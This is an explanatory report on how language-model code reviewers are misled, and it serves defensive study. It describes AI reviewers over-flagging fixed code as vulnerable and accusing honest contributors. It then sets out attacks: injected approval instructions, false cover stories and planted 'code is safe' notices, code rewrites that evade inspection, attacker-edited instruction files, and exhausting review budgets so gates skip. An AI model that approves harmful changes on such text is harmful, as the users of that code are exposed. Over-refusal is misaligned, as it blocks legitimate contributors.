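# Threat models for language models that review untrusted content

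## What does an automated reviewer do, and what can an attacker control?

An automated reviewer is a language-model system that reads a submission and produces findings, a verdict, or both. The submission may be a change to a program, a manuscript, a job application or a script. Some reviewers only comment, and a person reads the comments and decides. Others act as gates, where the verdict alone lets a submission through or stops it. Both kinds work on untrusted content, meaning any part of the input that an attacker could have written or changed. Submitters usually want a particular answer, and a few will cheat to get it.

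The best evidence on how automated review goes wrong comes from code review, where programmers propose changes through pull requests. A project keeps its code in a repository, with the official version on one branch. To change the code, someone edits a copy on another branch and then opens a pull request, which asks the project to merge the edited branch (the head branch) into the official one (the base branch). The pull request has a title, a description in which the author explains the change, a diff that lists the lines added and removed, and a thread where other people comment. Maintainers can set rules for the base branch, such as requiring at least one reviewer to approve a change before anyone merges it.

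### Instructions and material in one stream

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it. A reviewer's input therefore reaches the model as one long sequence containing the operator's instructions, then the submission, then anything else the system has fetched. Developers train models on role tags, extra tokens in the same sequence that label each part as the operator's instructions, a user's message, or material from a tool, such as a web page or a file.

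*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem in databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database can never run the contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it, the model may well obey. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that someone with fewer privileges can get to act on their behalf.

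Models often tell the parts apart, and how often they fail varies even when nobody is attacking. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text and then types a stray remark on the line below it. All 20 sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. An extra blank line didn't help, but explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rate in 19 of the 20 models; for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 32.0% to 11.7%. When the researchers also told the models to leave out anything beyond the markers, the rate dropped below 2% in 17 of the 20. These models mistook a user's words for pasted material, whereas an attacker needs the reverse. Still, the results show how much models depend on cues to find the boundary, and how much good labelling can help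 when nobody is trying to defeat it.

One of those cues is how the text sounds. Claude Opus 4.8 absorbed the stray remark in 56.0% of cases when it suited its surroundings, such as a code comment after a piece of code, and in 19.0% when it did not (the two kinds of remark also differed in meaning, so style may not explain all of the gap). Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the same effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's tag from the model's internal activity. Then they put messages from real users inside tool tags, which normally hold content such as web pages or files. Across four models, the classifier still rated this text 76% to 88% "user" on average, so the wording outweighed the label. This is a problem for a reviewer because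 the submitter controls the wording, even though the operator controls the labels.

The four models were all of moderate size, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether a different design or different training could produce reliable boundaries. David C thinks the problem is the technology itself. On either view, markers, warnings and training lower the risk but do not remove it, so someone who has to run a reviewer today does not need to settle the dispute.

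### A threat model, and a pull request to try it on

A threat model describes what a system has to withstand. It specifies what the operator wants to protect, who might attack, what the attackers can write, what they can observe, and what counts as success for them. Calling a reviewer "secure" has no definite meaning without those five things. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens.

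Suppose a small library serves files over the web from one public folder. Before it opens a file, a few lines of code check that the requested path is inside that folder. A pull request deletes those lines, and its author explains in the description that the check is redundant because another part of the program already does the same job. The diff is the same whether or not this claim is true. If it is, the change is harmless, but otherwise strangers can get files outside the folder, perhaps including passwords, from every program that uses the library.

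The main things to protect are the base branch and the people who depend on it, though the operator will also care about any passwords or keys the reviewer can reach and about the money and time that reviews take. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), a test of automated code reviewers, assumes an attacker who has gained contributor access to the repository and wants vulnerable code merged. Success should mean that the reviewer approves the change *and* that the change is still harmful, because an attacker who has to restore half of the path check to get approval may have gained nothing.

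Most of what the reviewer reads comes from the author of the change. In the setting that Melo and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees the repository's state, the diff, the commit messages (short notes attached to each saved change), the title, the description and the comments. In the file-library example, the author writes all of this except the existing code and other people's comments. The author can also attach images, which are untrusted content for any reviewer that accepts them. A person and a model may not see the same description. Microsoft's threat researchers found a public GitHub issue (a problem report) containing text that was invisible on the displayed page but present in the raw version that the model receives.

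The description can also influence what else the reviewer reads. According to GitHub's documentation, its automated reviewer, Copilot code review, is more likely to consult connected outside systems when a description mentions items in them, such as an issue or incident number. Anyone who can write to those systems can then also supply text that the reviewer reads.

Instruction files are easier to overlook. Many teams keep files in the repository that tell automated reviewers what to check and what to ignore. Copilot used to read them from the base branch, where a pull request can't change them until it is merged. In July 2026, GitHub switched it to the head branch so that teams could try out new instructions before merging them (GitHub, 2026). As a result, an attacker can rewrite the reviewer's guidance in the same pull request as a malicious change, though the rewrite appears in the diff,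 where an attentive person could spot it. How much such a file matters depends on the product. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation says that the contents of REVIEW.md go to every agent in the review as the highest-priority instructions, so anyone who can edit the copy that the reviewer reads is in effect one of its operators.

Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a project's own automation, once took some of its settings from the author's branch. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records this as a vulnerability. The fix restores the settings from the base branch before the agent starts. Those settings could cause programs to run, which is much worse than slanted review guidance, but for both kinds of file it matters which branch the reviewer reads them from.

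The author controls neither the reviewer's settings nor the branch rules, such as how many approvals a merge needs. Only administrators decide whether Copilot may approve anything and which parts of the repository its approvals can cover.

An attacker can also observe a lot in a public repository. Anyone can read the reviewer's comments and the configuration file that specifies how the reviewer runs and which tools it has, as Microsoft points out. Attackers can also copy the whole project and test attacks on the copy. The Microsoft researchers describe someone who was apparently using a copy of a documentation project to find out which attacks worked. Melo and colleagues test a weaker attacker, who gets one attempt and cannot revise it after seeing the reviewer's reply, and their results should be read with that in mind.

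### What the reviewer can touch, and what its verdict causes

A "read-only" reviewer can read files and data but can't change them. People often use the term as reassurance, but it describes only the reviewer's access. It doesn't describe the reviewer's authority, meaning what happens as a result of its verdict. A read-only reviewer can't delete the path check from the file library, but if the branch rules require its approval, that approval can allow a change that deletes the check to be merged.

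GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every Copilot review would include an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count toward the merge requirements. If an administrator turns on approvals, which are off by default, Copilot can also submit an approval that does count. Turning on approvals changes the effect of Copilot's review without changing what it reads or its limited ability to change the code.

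| | The verdict is advice | The verdict can satisfy a merge rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The system can only read the code** | Claude Code Review posts findings, and its check always ends as "neutral", so it never blocks a merge | Copilot code review with approvals on, in a repository that requires one approval |
| **The system can change the code** | Claude pushes a fix when someone tags it on a review comment, but a code owner still has to approve | Copilot cloud agent commits fixes to a pull request, and Copilot code review, with approvals on, approves the result |

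The reviewers in the top row only read the code, though Anthropic's needs write permission to post its comments and its check result. The lower left cell is a workflow that Anthropic teaches in its training material. The lower right cell requires two agents. According to GitHub's documentation, a user can send a review comment to Copilot cloud agent, the company's coding agent, which can commit a fix straight to the same pull request. Since August, Copilot code review has also been able to review pull requests opened by bots, including the cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). An attacker who can influence both agents can target a pipeline that writes code and signs off on it, even though neither agent does both.

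A product's place in the table can also change. One setting moves Copilot from left to right, and a team can move Claude Code Review the same way by writing a short script that blocks merges based on its findings.

### Injection, framing and evasion

Whoever wrote the file-library change could try to mislead the reviewer in different ways. One is prompt injection, which means placing text in the content so that the model takes it as an instruction. For example, the description or a code comment might include a line telling the reviewer to approve the change. This works only if the model mistakes that line for an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

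The claim that the check is redundant is an example of framing, an accompanying account, true or false, that changes how the reviewer judges the same content without giving it an order. Melo and colleagues isolated this effect by taking real security fixes from the history of public projects, reversing them to restore the old vulnerability, and submitting each reversal with 15 different kinds of cover story while the code stayed the same. One of the 15, "Unsafe Optimization", closely matches the running example, since the author removes a security check and argues that something else already handles the risk. Kimi K2.5, one of the models they tested, approved such a change with the comment that it "removes redundant defensive code". Reviewers in the study often noticed the deleted check, repeated the author's explanation, and approved the change without looking for the other protection.

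In evasion, the attacker shapes the content itself so that an honest inspection misses the harm. NIST defines evasion for classifiers as altering an input so that it still resembles the original but gets the label the attacker wants. In the file library, the author would keep a path check but rewrite it so that it looks equivalent to the old one and isn't. The description of the change could then be bland.

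The distinction between injection, framing and evasion matters because they need different remedies. A model that perfectly separated instructions from material would be immune to injection but just as open to framing, because a description is part of the material a reviewer is supposed to read. Withholding the description would prevent framing through the description, but it would also remove every honest explanation and do nothing about evasion, which requires closer inspection or better tests. Real submissions mix the methods, and some sentences are hard to classify. A false statement that a senior maintainer has already approved the change is framing if the model weighs it as evidence, but closer to injection if the model treats it as settling the matter.

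A wrongful rejection can be as useful to an attacker as a wrongful approval. Suppose the path check has already been removed, and someone else opens an honest pull request to restore it. Anyone who benefits from the missing check would want to delay that request. Many reviewers also read comments from third parties, so an outsider may be able to trigger a false alarm against someone else's change. NIST's category of "integrity violation", which covers forcing a system into outputs that suit the attacker, seems broad enough to include both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, although NIST wrote it with predictive systems in mind. SEVRA-Bench measures only wrongful approvals.

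Other attackers don't care about the verdict. A reviewer often runs in an environment that holds passwords and access keys, and an attacker may want those, as in the flaw that Microsoft reported in Claude Code Action in April 2026. Or the attacker may want to use up the capacity for review. Anthropic puts the average cost of one of its code reviews at $15 to $25, and a team can choose to run one every time somebody adds to a pull request. At those prices, a monthly cap of $1,000 pays for 40 to 67 reviews. Once the cap is reached, the system posts a comment saying that it skipped the review, and the pull request can still be merged. An attacker who could trigger enough reviews to reach the cap would then submit the deletion of the path check.

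## How are reviewers misled, and how often?

Framing is the easiest of the three methods to measure, because a researcher can keep the code fixed and change only what the author says about it. If the reviewer's verdict then changes more often than chance would explain, the framing caused the difference. This is why most of the controlled evidence is about framing. There is less on evasion, and very little on pull requests that contain instructions to approve them.

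### Claims a reviewer can't check

Melo and colleagues built SEVRA-Bench from 150 reversed security fixes. For every fix, language models wrote a title and description in each of the 15 styles of cover story, which gave 2,250 pull requests. The flaws cover ten common types, such as SQL injection, where a program runs an attacker's input as a database command, and use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has released. The reviewer is a model with tools for reading the changed files and searching the rest of the code. The researchers told it to review the pull request but didn't mention security, because they wanted to know whether it would raise security concerns unprompted.

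They report two measures. The refusal rate is the share of these harmful pull requests that the reviewer rejects. The security reason rate counts a rejection only if another model judges that the reviewer's explanation identifies the security problem. The second measure is useful because a reviewer sometimes rejects a dangerous change for its style, which an attacker can fix. It is also a bit harsh. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two best reviewers overall, reached only 30% and 20% on use-after-free flaws, where reviewers often described the memory bug correctly but didn't mention what an attacker could do with it.

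Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 refused roughly 70% or more of the pull requests under every cover story. The other five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast) did much worse. They refused fewer than 35% when the description claimed that the change carried out a decision the team had already approved, or that a named dependency required it, and about half or more when it claimed that the change improved security.

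The stories that worked best made claims the reviewer couldn't check. When a description said that new tests covered the change, the reviewer could look for them, and GPT-5.4-nano often rejected such pull requests because there weren't any. But nothing in the diff contradicts a claim that the team settled the matter in an earlier discussion. GLM-5 did worst against this story. Of the changes it approved with this story, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with a different description. In one case it rejected a diff for "removing critical security features under false pretenses" and approved the identical diff as a cleanup. GLM-5 could evidently recognise the problem in the code but still approved the change when the description gave it a reason to.

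A reviewer becomes suspicious when the diff contradicts a claim, but when the reviewer can't check the claim, it has to decide whether to trust the author. A cautious reviewer would hold the change until a person confirmed the earlier approval, but the weaker models usually took the author's word. The file-library author's claim falls between these cases because a reviewer can settle it by searching the repository, though the reviewers in SEVRA-Bench often didn't.

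Some weaknesses were specific to one model. A plea about customers suffering through an outage cut Grok Code Fast's refusal rate to 10%, its lowest for any story, whereas DeepSeek V4-Flash responded to the urgency by reasoning for longer and refused 80% of the time. A team that switches models therefore can't assume that the new model will have the same weaknesses as the old one.

These rates don't estimate how often a reviewer would fail in ordinary use, because Melo and colleagues deliberately kept the hard cases. They first ran two cheap models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, on all 2,250 pull requests and kept the 1,062 that at least one model approved. A model that refused 80% of these and all of the discarded ones would have refused about 91% of the full set. The two cheap models are also among the eight in the final results, so the selection partly explains their poor scores.

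A bigger gap is that Melo and colleagues report no results on harmless pull requests. A reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect refusal rate. The security reason rate helps a little, since a blanket refusal wouldn't name the flaw, but neither measure shows how much honest work a reviewer would block. In about a quarter of its reviews, Opus 4.7 described the pull request as a fabricated justification, social engineering or a deliberate attempt to reintroduce a flaw. That is impressive in a test where every pull request is an attack, but the test doesn't show how often the model would accuse an honest contributor.

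Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, asked six models whether files from real projects contained a vulnerability. They used 247 vulnerable files and 250 in which the developers had fixed the vulnerability. Given a neutral prompt, five of the models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files but also at least 88% of the fixed ones. The researchers checked 240 of the alarms on fixed files by hand and judged 75% to be false. Some of the alarms pointed to real bugs of another kind.

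The models were then told in the prompt that the code was free of the vulnerability. Without this claim, GPT-4o-mini had barely distinguished vulnerable files from fixed ones, flagging 97.2% of the former and 96.8% of the latter. With it, the model flagged few files of either kind (3.6% and 2.0%). Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell much less, from 95.7% to 88.8%.

### Crude and tailored persuasion

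Attackers control a change's description, commit message and code comments but not the reviewer's prompt, so Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a second experiment with those three kinds of text. They reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects into private copies of those projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes, using each project's own review prompt, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review product, reviewed the other 16. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a bug in its review pipeline.

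The first attack used the same templates for every change. The templates invoked an expert, declared the code correct, or gave the change a misleading purpose, and the researchers tried every combination in 264 tests. Only one vulnerability that a reviewer had rejected got through, and the reviewer rejected it again in all five reruns.

Sometimes the templates backfired. Claude Code approved one change with a bare description but rejected it when a template claimed that the change added a protection, because the code plainly removed one. In another review it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments." Unlike a boring pull request, a crude claim draws attention to the code or to the author's motives.

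Invented approvals and expert assessments were among the most effective stories in SEVRA-Bench, but they worked mainly on the weaker models, and a language model had written each one to suit its diff.

In the second attack, a language model again wrote a separate case for each change. It drew its arguments from the code, followed the project's usual style and avoided appeals to authority. On the first attempt, Claude Code approved 8 of 17 changes (one of which had also passed with the bare description), and CodeRabbit approved 7 of 16. One description included what looked like a mathematical proof that nobody could get around the project's access rules, and the reviewer gave that change 10 out of 10 for security. When the attacker could also revise the text after each rejection, the two reviewers together approved 32 of 33 changes.

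Luck explains little of this. When the researchers resubmitted each rejected bare version ten times, Claude Code approved only 4% of the attempts and CodeRabbit 8%. When they repeated the review five times for each version approved with the tailored text, Claude Code approved it again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

They also reviewed the same changes again with the description, commit message and comments removed. The only changes that still passed were those that had passed with the bare description, so the persuasive text accounted for all the additional approvals. For Claude Code, most of the effect came from the description, while CodeRabbit still approved 11 of its 16 changes when only the description was missing.

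The one failure in the 33 was a change that passed outside input to a command that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged the command every time, whatever the author wrote around it. Some flaws are so recognisable that no explanation gets them past the reviewer, and an attacker who can choose the flaw would presumably choose a different kind.

### Comments inside the code

An operator who hides a pull request's description from the reviewer may still leave in the code comments, which sit next to the code they describe. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one known flaw. The models reviewed every program without comments and again with comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the risky lines. The study also tested other comment styles and some defences, for a total of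 14,012 evaluations.

The comments made no reliable difference. The share of flaws that a model missed rose by at most 4 percentage points and fell by as much as 5, and none of the eight changes was statistically significant. The changes on individual flaws also look like noise. With the comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 flaws that it had found without them, and found 11 that it had missed. More elaborate comments that named reviewers or cited real standards worked no better, although Thornton tried these on only 30 of the programs, which happened to be easier than the rest.

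Several features of the design favour the reviewer. The programs were only 15 to 60 lines long, so there was little code to search for the flaw. The comments never changed in response to a review. Scoring was by keyword, so a model that repeated a comment's assurance about injection could be credited with finding the injection. Thornton audited 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and found one such case, and argues that scoring errors cancel out because both versions of a program are scored with the same keywords. These errors may not cancel out, since the bare version has no comment to repeat. The test also included no harmless programs, so a model that flagged every program would again have looked excellent.

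Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, got the opposite result. Comments that an attacking model kept rewriting misled four vulnerability detectors in 91% to 100% of cases, though the detectors ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and small Qwen models. The rewriting probably matters a lot, at least against weak models like these. Thornton's three open-source models were also weak, finding only 53% to 72% of the flaws in bare code, yet the fixed comments misled them no more than they misled the commercial models.

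### Planted notices and very large files

The third source of evidence on comments, Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), began with real attacks. Customers had uploaded scripts to run on the company's network, and some of the scripts contained thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, telling any AI reader that the code was safe. Cloudflare classes these notices as prompt injection. Insofar as they make false claims about the code rather than give orders, they are closer to framing, and a model could believe them without mistaking anyone for its operator.

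To measure the effect, the company's researchers planted similar notices in 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and made 18,400 calls to seven models, which the report doesn't name. The effect depended on the model and the number of planted comments. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the original scripts and 67% of those with 20 planted comments. At 1,000 comments, most models flagged more scripts, and one cheaper model flagged 91%. One model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the notices were in Russian, which it treated as a sign of manipulation.

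Cloudflare considers the comments' share of the file more important, concluding that planted comments deceive the models when that share is small but expose the attacker when it is large. When the comments made up less than 1% of a script, the models flagged 53.3% of scripts on average, compared with 67.3% of the originals. When they made up more than 25%, the models flagged 99%.

That conclusion is hard to separate from the much larger effect of file size in the same data. The models flagged nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. Twenty comments are a tiny share of a 3 MB file and a sizeable share of a very small one. The group with under 1% comments must therefore lean towards large files, which the models missed anyway, and the group with over 25% towards small files, which they caught anyway. A fair test would compare files of similar size with and without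 comments. Cloudflare mentions one such comparison, in which a moderate number of comments *raised* detection by 4.9 points. The comments may still do some harm, since the cheaper model's fall from 90% to 67% came on the same 100 scripts, but the 14-point drop doesn't measure that harm.

The size effect has two possible causes. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so the researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts for at least some models, and a model can't find malicious code that it never received. No script over 3 MB would have fitted into any of them. But Cloudflare also reports that models missed malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries surrounded it. It would be useful to know how much each cause contributes, because an operator can automatically detect the first but not the second.

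At 1,000 comments, some of the strongest models also stopped answering in the required format and returned garbled text or refusals. The researchers excluded malformed answers from their statistics. If a real pipeline lets the script through when no verdict arrives, the attacker succeeds without persuading the model of anything.

### The same attacks on newer models

An attack that succeeded in 97% of cases against older reviewers may rarely work on newer ones. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) provides the best comparison so far. Gong, Zhang and colleagues collected 159 known vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit that they had reused or written. They then tested the three earlier text attacks, and their own attack that changes the code, on two newer reviewers, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. An attack counted as successful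 only if the reviewer approved the change and an exploit still worked on the approved code. Each method had up to five attempts at each vulnerability.

| Attack | Result in the original study | Success against Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover stories from Melo and colleagues | Weaker models refused under 35% for the best stories | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Tailored descriptions from Alexopoulos and colleagues | 32 of 33 approved | 8.2% | 1.3% |
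| Rewritten comments from Wu and Nita-Rotaru | 91% to 100% misled | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Changes to the code itself, from Gong and colleagues | New in this study | 20.8% | 15.7% |

The text attacks nearly stopped working. Against GPT-5.5, each succeeded on 2 of the 159 vulnerabilities. The cover stories had a 4.4% success rate against Sonnet 5, but even that may have little to do with persuasion. In the code-changing attack, Sonnet 5 passed 6.3% of the pull requests at the first submission, when they had a neutral description and the attacker had received no feedback. The counts are too small to rank two figures this close, but the cover stories probably added little to what Sonnet 5 misses anyway.

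Better models are an obvious explanation for the fall, but not the only one. These reviewers could run the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't allow, and their prompt told them to check security and inspect every changed part independently. The rerun of the tailored attack changed only the title and description and allowed five submissions, while the original also changed commit messages and comments and allowed eleven. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Gong and colleagues were also comparing their own attack with their versions of other people's, and they may not have made those versions as effective as possible.

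Attacks that changed the code worked much better than attacks that changed the text. In one case very like the file library, the approved version checked the requested path correctly but still followed links from the public folder to files outside it. The reviewer approved it after testing several forbidden paths and finding that the program blocked them. Two of the three text attacks could also be revised after each rejection, so feedback alone doesn't explain the code attacks' advantage.

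A stronger model reduced the problem but did not remove it. Gong and colleagues took the 33 vulnerabilities on which the code-changing attack had fooled Sonnet 5 and repeated the attack with Fable 5.1 as the reviewer, under the same prompt. Fable 5.1 approved harmful code in 15 of them. Its failure rate on all 159 vulnerabilities would be much lower, because these 33 had all already fooled Sonnet 5.

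They also tested harmless changes, which SEVRA-Bench does not. All six of their reviewer setups approved every one of the developers' real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, 198 reviews in total. This is a far better result than that of the models that flagged at least 88% of fixed files, but these reviewers used newer models and had an easier task, judging one change rather than declaring a whole file free of flaws. A real security fix is also about the most welcome kind of pull request. A harder test would be an honest change that removes a check that really is redundant, but none of these studies includes one.

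### Which method matters most, and for whom

For the strongest models in these studies, evasion is the most serious of the three. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all of the persuasive text but still approved a fair amount of harmful code when the attacker reshaped it. In Cloudflare's tests, the size of a file mattered far more than the notices planted in it. An attacker who knows which flaws a model tends to miss may not even need a disguise, and can simply use one of those flaws. Thornton found that, in code with no comments, four of five commercial models missed a login check whose running time leaks information, and three missed a flaw that depends on two events happening in an unlucky order.

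Framing still matters when the reviewer runs on a cheaper or older model, as many will because the operator pays for every review, and when the attacker combines framing with evasion. When Gong and colleagues let the attacker change the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, success against Sonnet 5 rose from 20.8% to 44.0%. Adding only the description or only the replies made no statistically significant difference. A half-finished repair with a good explanation seems to be more convincing than either alone, so the low success rates for text alone shouldn't be too reassuring.

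Injection is the hardest to rank because none of these studies measured the effect of instructions to the reviewer separately, and developers' published injection tests mostly concern other tasks. The crude templates failed partly because they looked like manipulation. A blunt command to approve would presumably look even more like manipulation, but that is a guess from related evidence.

How far these results carry over to products is uncertain. Alexopoulos and colleagues came closest to real use, testing CodeRabbit as customers get it and Claude Code with the projects' own prompts. But their Claude models were of the 4.5 generation, and Sonnet 5's results suggest that a rerun with newer models would look quite different. Melo and colleagues used a short generic prompt that no serious vendor would ship, and Thornton gave models isolated snippets without the surrounding repository. None of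 the six studies reports results for GitHub's Copilot code review or Anthropic's hosted Code Review. Those products add their own prompts, tools and filters, which could make a reviewer better or worse than the bare model. For example, a bug in CodeRabbit's pipeline let three undisguised vulnerabilities through.

The choice of flaws adds further uncertainty. Apart from Thornton's programs and Cloudflare's scripts, the flaws all come from public records or code derived from them, so a model may have seen the original report or the fix during training. Melo and colleagues point out that this could make reviewers look better than they are. Attacks could well succeed more often with a new flaw that has no public report or fix.

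## What does a misled reviewer cost when it comments, and when it decides?

The failure rates in the studies so far measure how often reviewers reach wrong verdicts, but a wrong verdict does no damage until somebody or something acts on it. If the reviewer only comments, a person also has to miss the problem before a harmful change gets in. If the reviewer decides whether to accept the change, nobody else may look at it. A 20% failure rate could therefore be tolerable for a reviewer that comments but reckless for one that decides.

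### Five ways to use the same reviewer

Suppose someone submits one harmful pull request, such as one that deletes the file library's path check. Let *m* be the chance that the automated reviewer misses the harm. A person also checks the change and can miss the harm. Let *h0* be the chance that the person lets the change through when there is no automated reviewer, *hs* the chance when the reviewer is silent about the harm, and *hf* the chance when the reviewer flags it. A flag should make people more careful, so *hf* is normally below *h0*. Silence may make them less careful, in which case *hs* is above *h0*.

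With no reviewer, the change passes with chance h0.

When the reviewer only comments, it misses the harm with probability m, and the person then lets the harm through with probability hs. If the reviewer flags the harm, the person still lets it through with probability hf. The total probability that the harm passes is therefore m·hs + (1−m)·hf.

With a sole gate, the person drops out of the calculation and the chance is just m.

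A project can also require both the reviewer's approval and a person's. A harmful change then passes only if the reviewer misses the harm and the person, seeing no objection, approves it, which gives m·hs. This assumes that nobody can overrule the reviewer's objection. If a maintainer can, the reviewer is only commenting.

Finally, approval from either the reviewer or a person may be enough. A harmful change then passes if the reviewer misses the harm, or if the reviewer flags it and a person approves it anyway, so the chance that it passes is m + (1−m)·hf. A repository works this way if it requires one approval and counts Copilot's.

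| Arrangement | Chance that the harmful change passes | With m = 0.2 | With m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | h0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Comment-only | m·hs + (1−m)·hf | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Sole gate | m | 0.20 | 1 |
| Required in addition to a person | m·hs | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Either approval suffices | m + (1−m)·hf | 0.36 | 1 |

The table uses invented values for the person (h0 = 0.5, hs = 0.6 and hf = 0.2) because none of the code review studies described so far measured them. It is therefore useful for comparing arrangements, but not for predicting what will happen in a real project.

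When m is 0.2, every arrangement beats having no reviewer. The sole gate also does better than the commenter, at 0.20 against 0.28, because people sometimes ignore a correct warning and a gate doesn't let them. This is an argument for gates, but it holds only while m stays low.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) used the formula for the commenter in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They applied it to specialists who read breast X-rays with the help of a program that marks suspicious areas. The program can miss a cancer, the specialist decides whether to recall the patient, and the specialist's error rate depends on whether the program was right.

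The two arrangements with joint approval have a precedent in economics. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which two people must both approve a project with organisations in which either can approve it alone. If each person independently approves a bad project with probability p, the first kind of organisation accepts it with probability p² and the second with probability p(2−p). At p = 0.3, those probabilities are 9% and 51%.

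Their two judges decide independently, whereas a maintainer usually knows what the automated reviewer found. This matters a lot when either approval suffices. If people ignored the reviewer, hs and hf would both equal h0, and the harmful change would pass with probability 0.60. That is worse than having no reviewer, because an extra approver whose approval is enough gives a harmful change another way to pass. The table has 0.36 only because people take the flags seriously.

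### When an attack fools the reviewer every time

If an attacker has found a change, or a description of one, that the reviewer always passes, the sole gate gives no protection, and neither does the arrangement in which either approval suffices. The commenter does much less damage. With m at 1, the change passes with chance hs, so a misled commenter is worse than no reviewer only if hs is above h0, which happens when people rely on the reviewer and look less carefully because it found nothing.

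In the invented example, reliance costs ten percentage points, the difference between 0.60 and 0.50. Against that, the commenter helps whenever it does flag the harm. It is worth having as long as m·hs + (1−m)·hf is less than h0, which rearranges to

m < (h0 − hf) / (hs − hf) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

So a reviewer that comments is better than no reviewer as long as it misses fewer than three quarters of harmful changes. This threshold is sensitive to how much people rely on the reviewer. If hs were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the threshold would drop to 0.5. If people looked just as carefully whether or not the reviewer had been silent, the threshold would be 1, and even a useless commenter would do no harm except waste money.

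People can rely heavily on a computer aid's output. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), breast-screening specialists using a computer aid recalled only 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while another group working without the aid recalled 46% of the same cancers. The researchers couldn't assign specialists to the groups at random, and the test contained unusually many of the aid's failures, so the gap may be smaller in a clinic.

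Requiring the reviewer's approval in addition to a person's also gives 0.60 when m is 1. The attacker can always get the reviewer's approval, so requiring it adds no obstacle, and the person may check less carefully because of it. A maintainer who calls this setup "two reviews" describes the procedure accurately but overstates the protection, at least against this attacker.

The arrangements also differ in how much harm a partly successful attack adds. Each percentage point that an attack adds to m raises the chance of harm by 0.4 points with a commenter, 0.6 when both must approve, 0.8 when either suffices, and a full point with a sole gate. The commenter's figure of 0.4 is hs − hf, which Strigini and colleagues call the "importance index" of the machine. An index of 1 means that the person's decision is right exactly when the machine's output is, so the person's review adds nothing.

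The measured failure rates fall in the range where these differences matter. Gong and colleagues' combined attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 44.0% of the vulnerabilities. With m at 0.44 and the same invented human values, a harmful change would pass with probability 0.38 if the reviewer only comments, 0.44 if it alone decides, 0.26 if both it and a person must approve, and 0.55 if either approval is enough. Letting the reviewer decide alone is now worse than having it comment, as it is whenever m exceeds a third, and accepting either approval is now worse than having no reviewer. This is only a rough illustration. The attacker in that study had up to five attempts at each vulnerability, and a maintainer might well become suspicious of an author who came back five times.

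Holding the human values fixed while the attack raises m is also optimistic, because the maintainer reads the same description as the reviewer. In SEVRA-Bench, models often repeated the author's explanation when they approved a change, so the maintainer may read a false claim twice and think that someone has checked it. That would raise hs above its value when the reviewer is merely silent.

Agents also contain checks that decide whether an action goes ahead. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* of July 2026 showed that coding agents with automatic command approval could run an attacker's program while reviewing untrusted code.

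### Why average accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is almost useless for estimating m. If one pull request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so it would outscore a reviewer that a vendor reports as 99% accurate. A better test would measure the miss rate on harmful changes alone, but that average can also mislead because an attacker doesn't pick a harmful change at random.

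Suppose half of all harmful changes are obvious and half are subtle. The reviewer catches every obvious one and misses 40% of the subtle ones, so m averages 0.2. When the reviewer is silent, people would let through 30% of the obvious changes and 90% of the subtle ones, so hs averages 0.6. Both averages match the earlier example, and multiplying them gives 0.12 for a project that requires both approvals. The correct figure is 0.18, because no obvious changes pass and 36% of the subtle ones do (0.4 × 0.9), and subtle changes are half the total.

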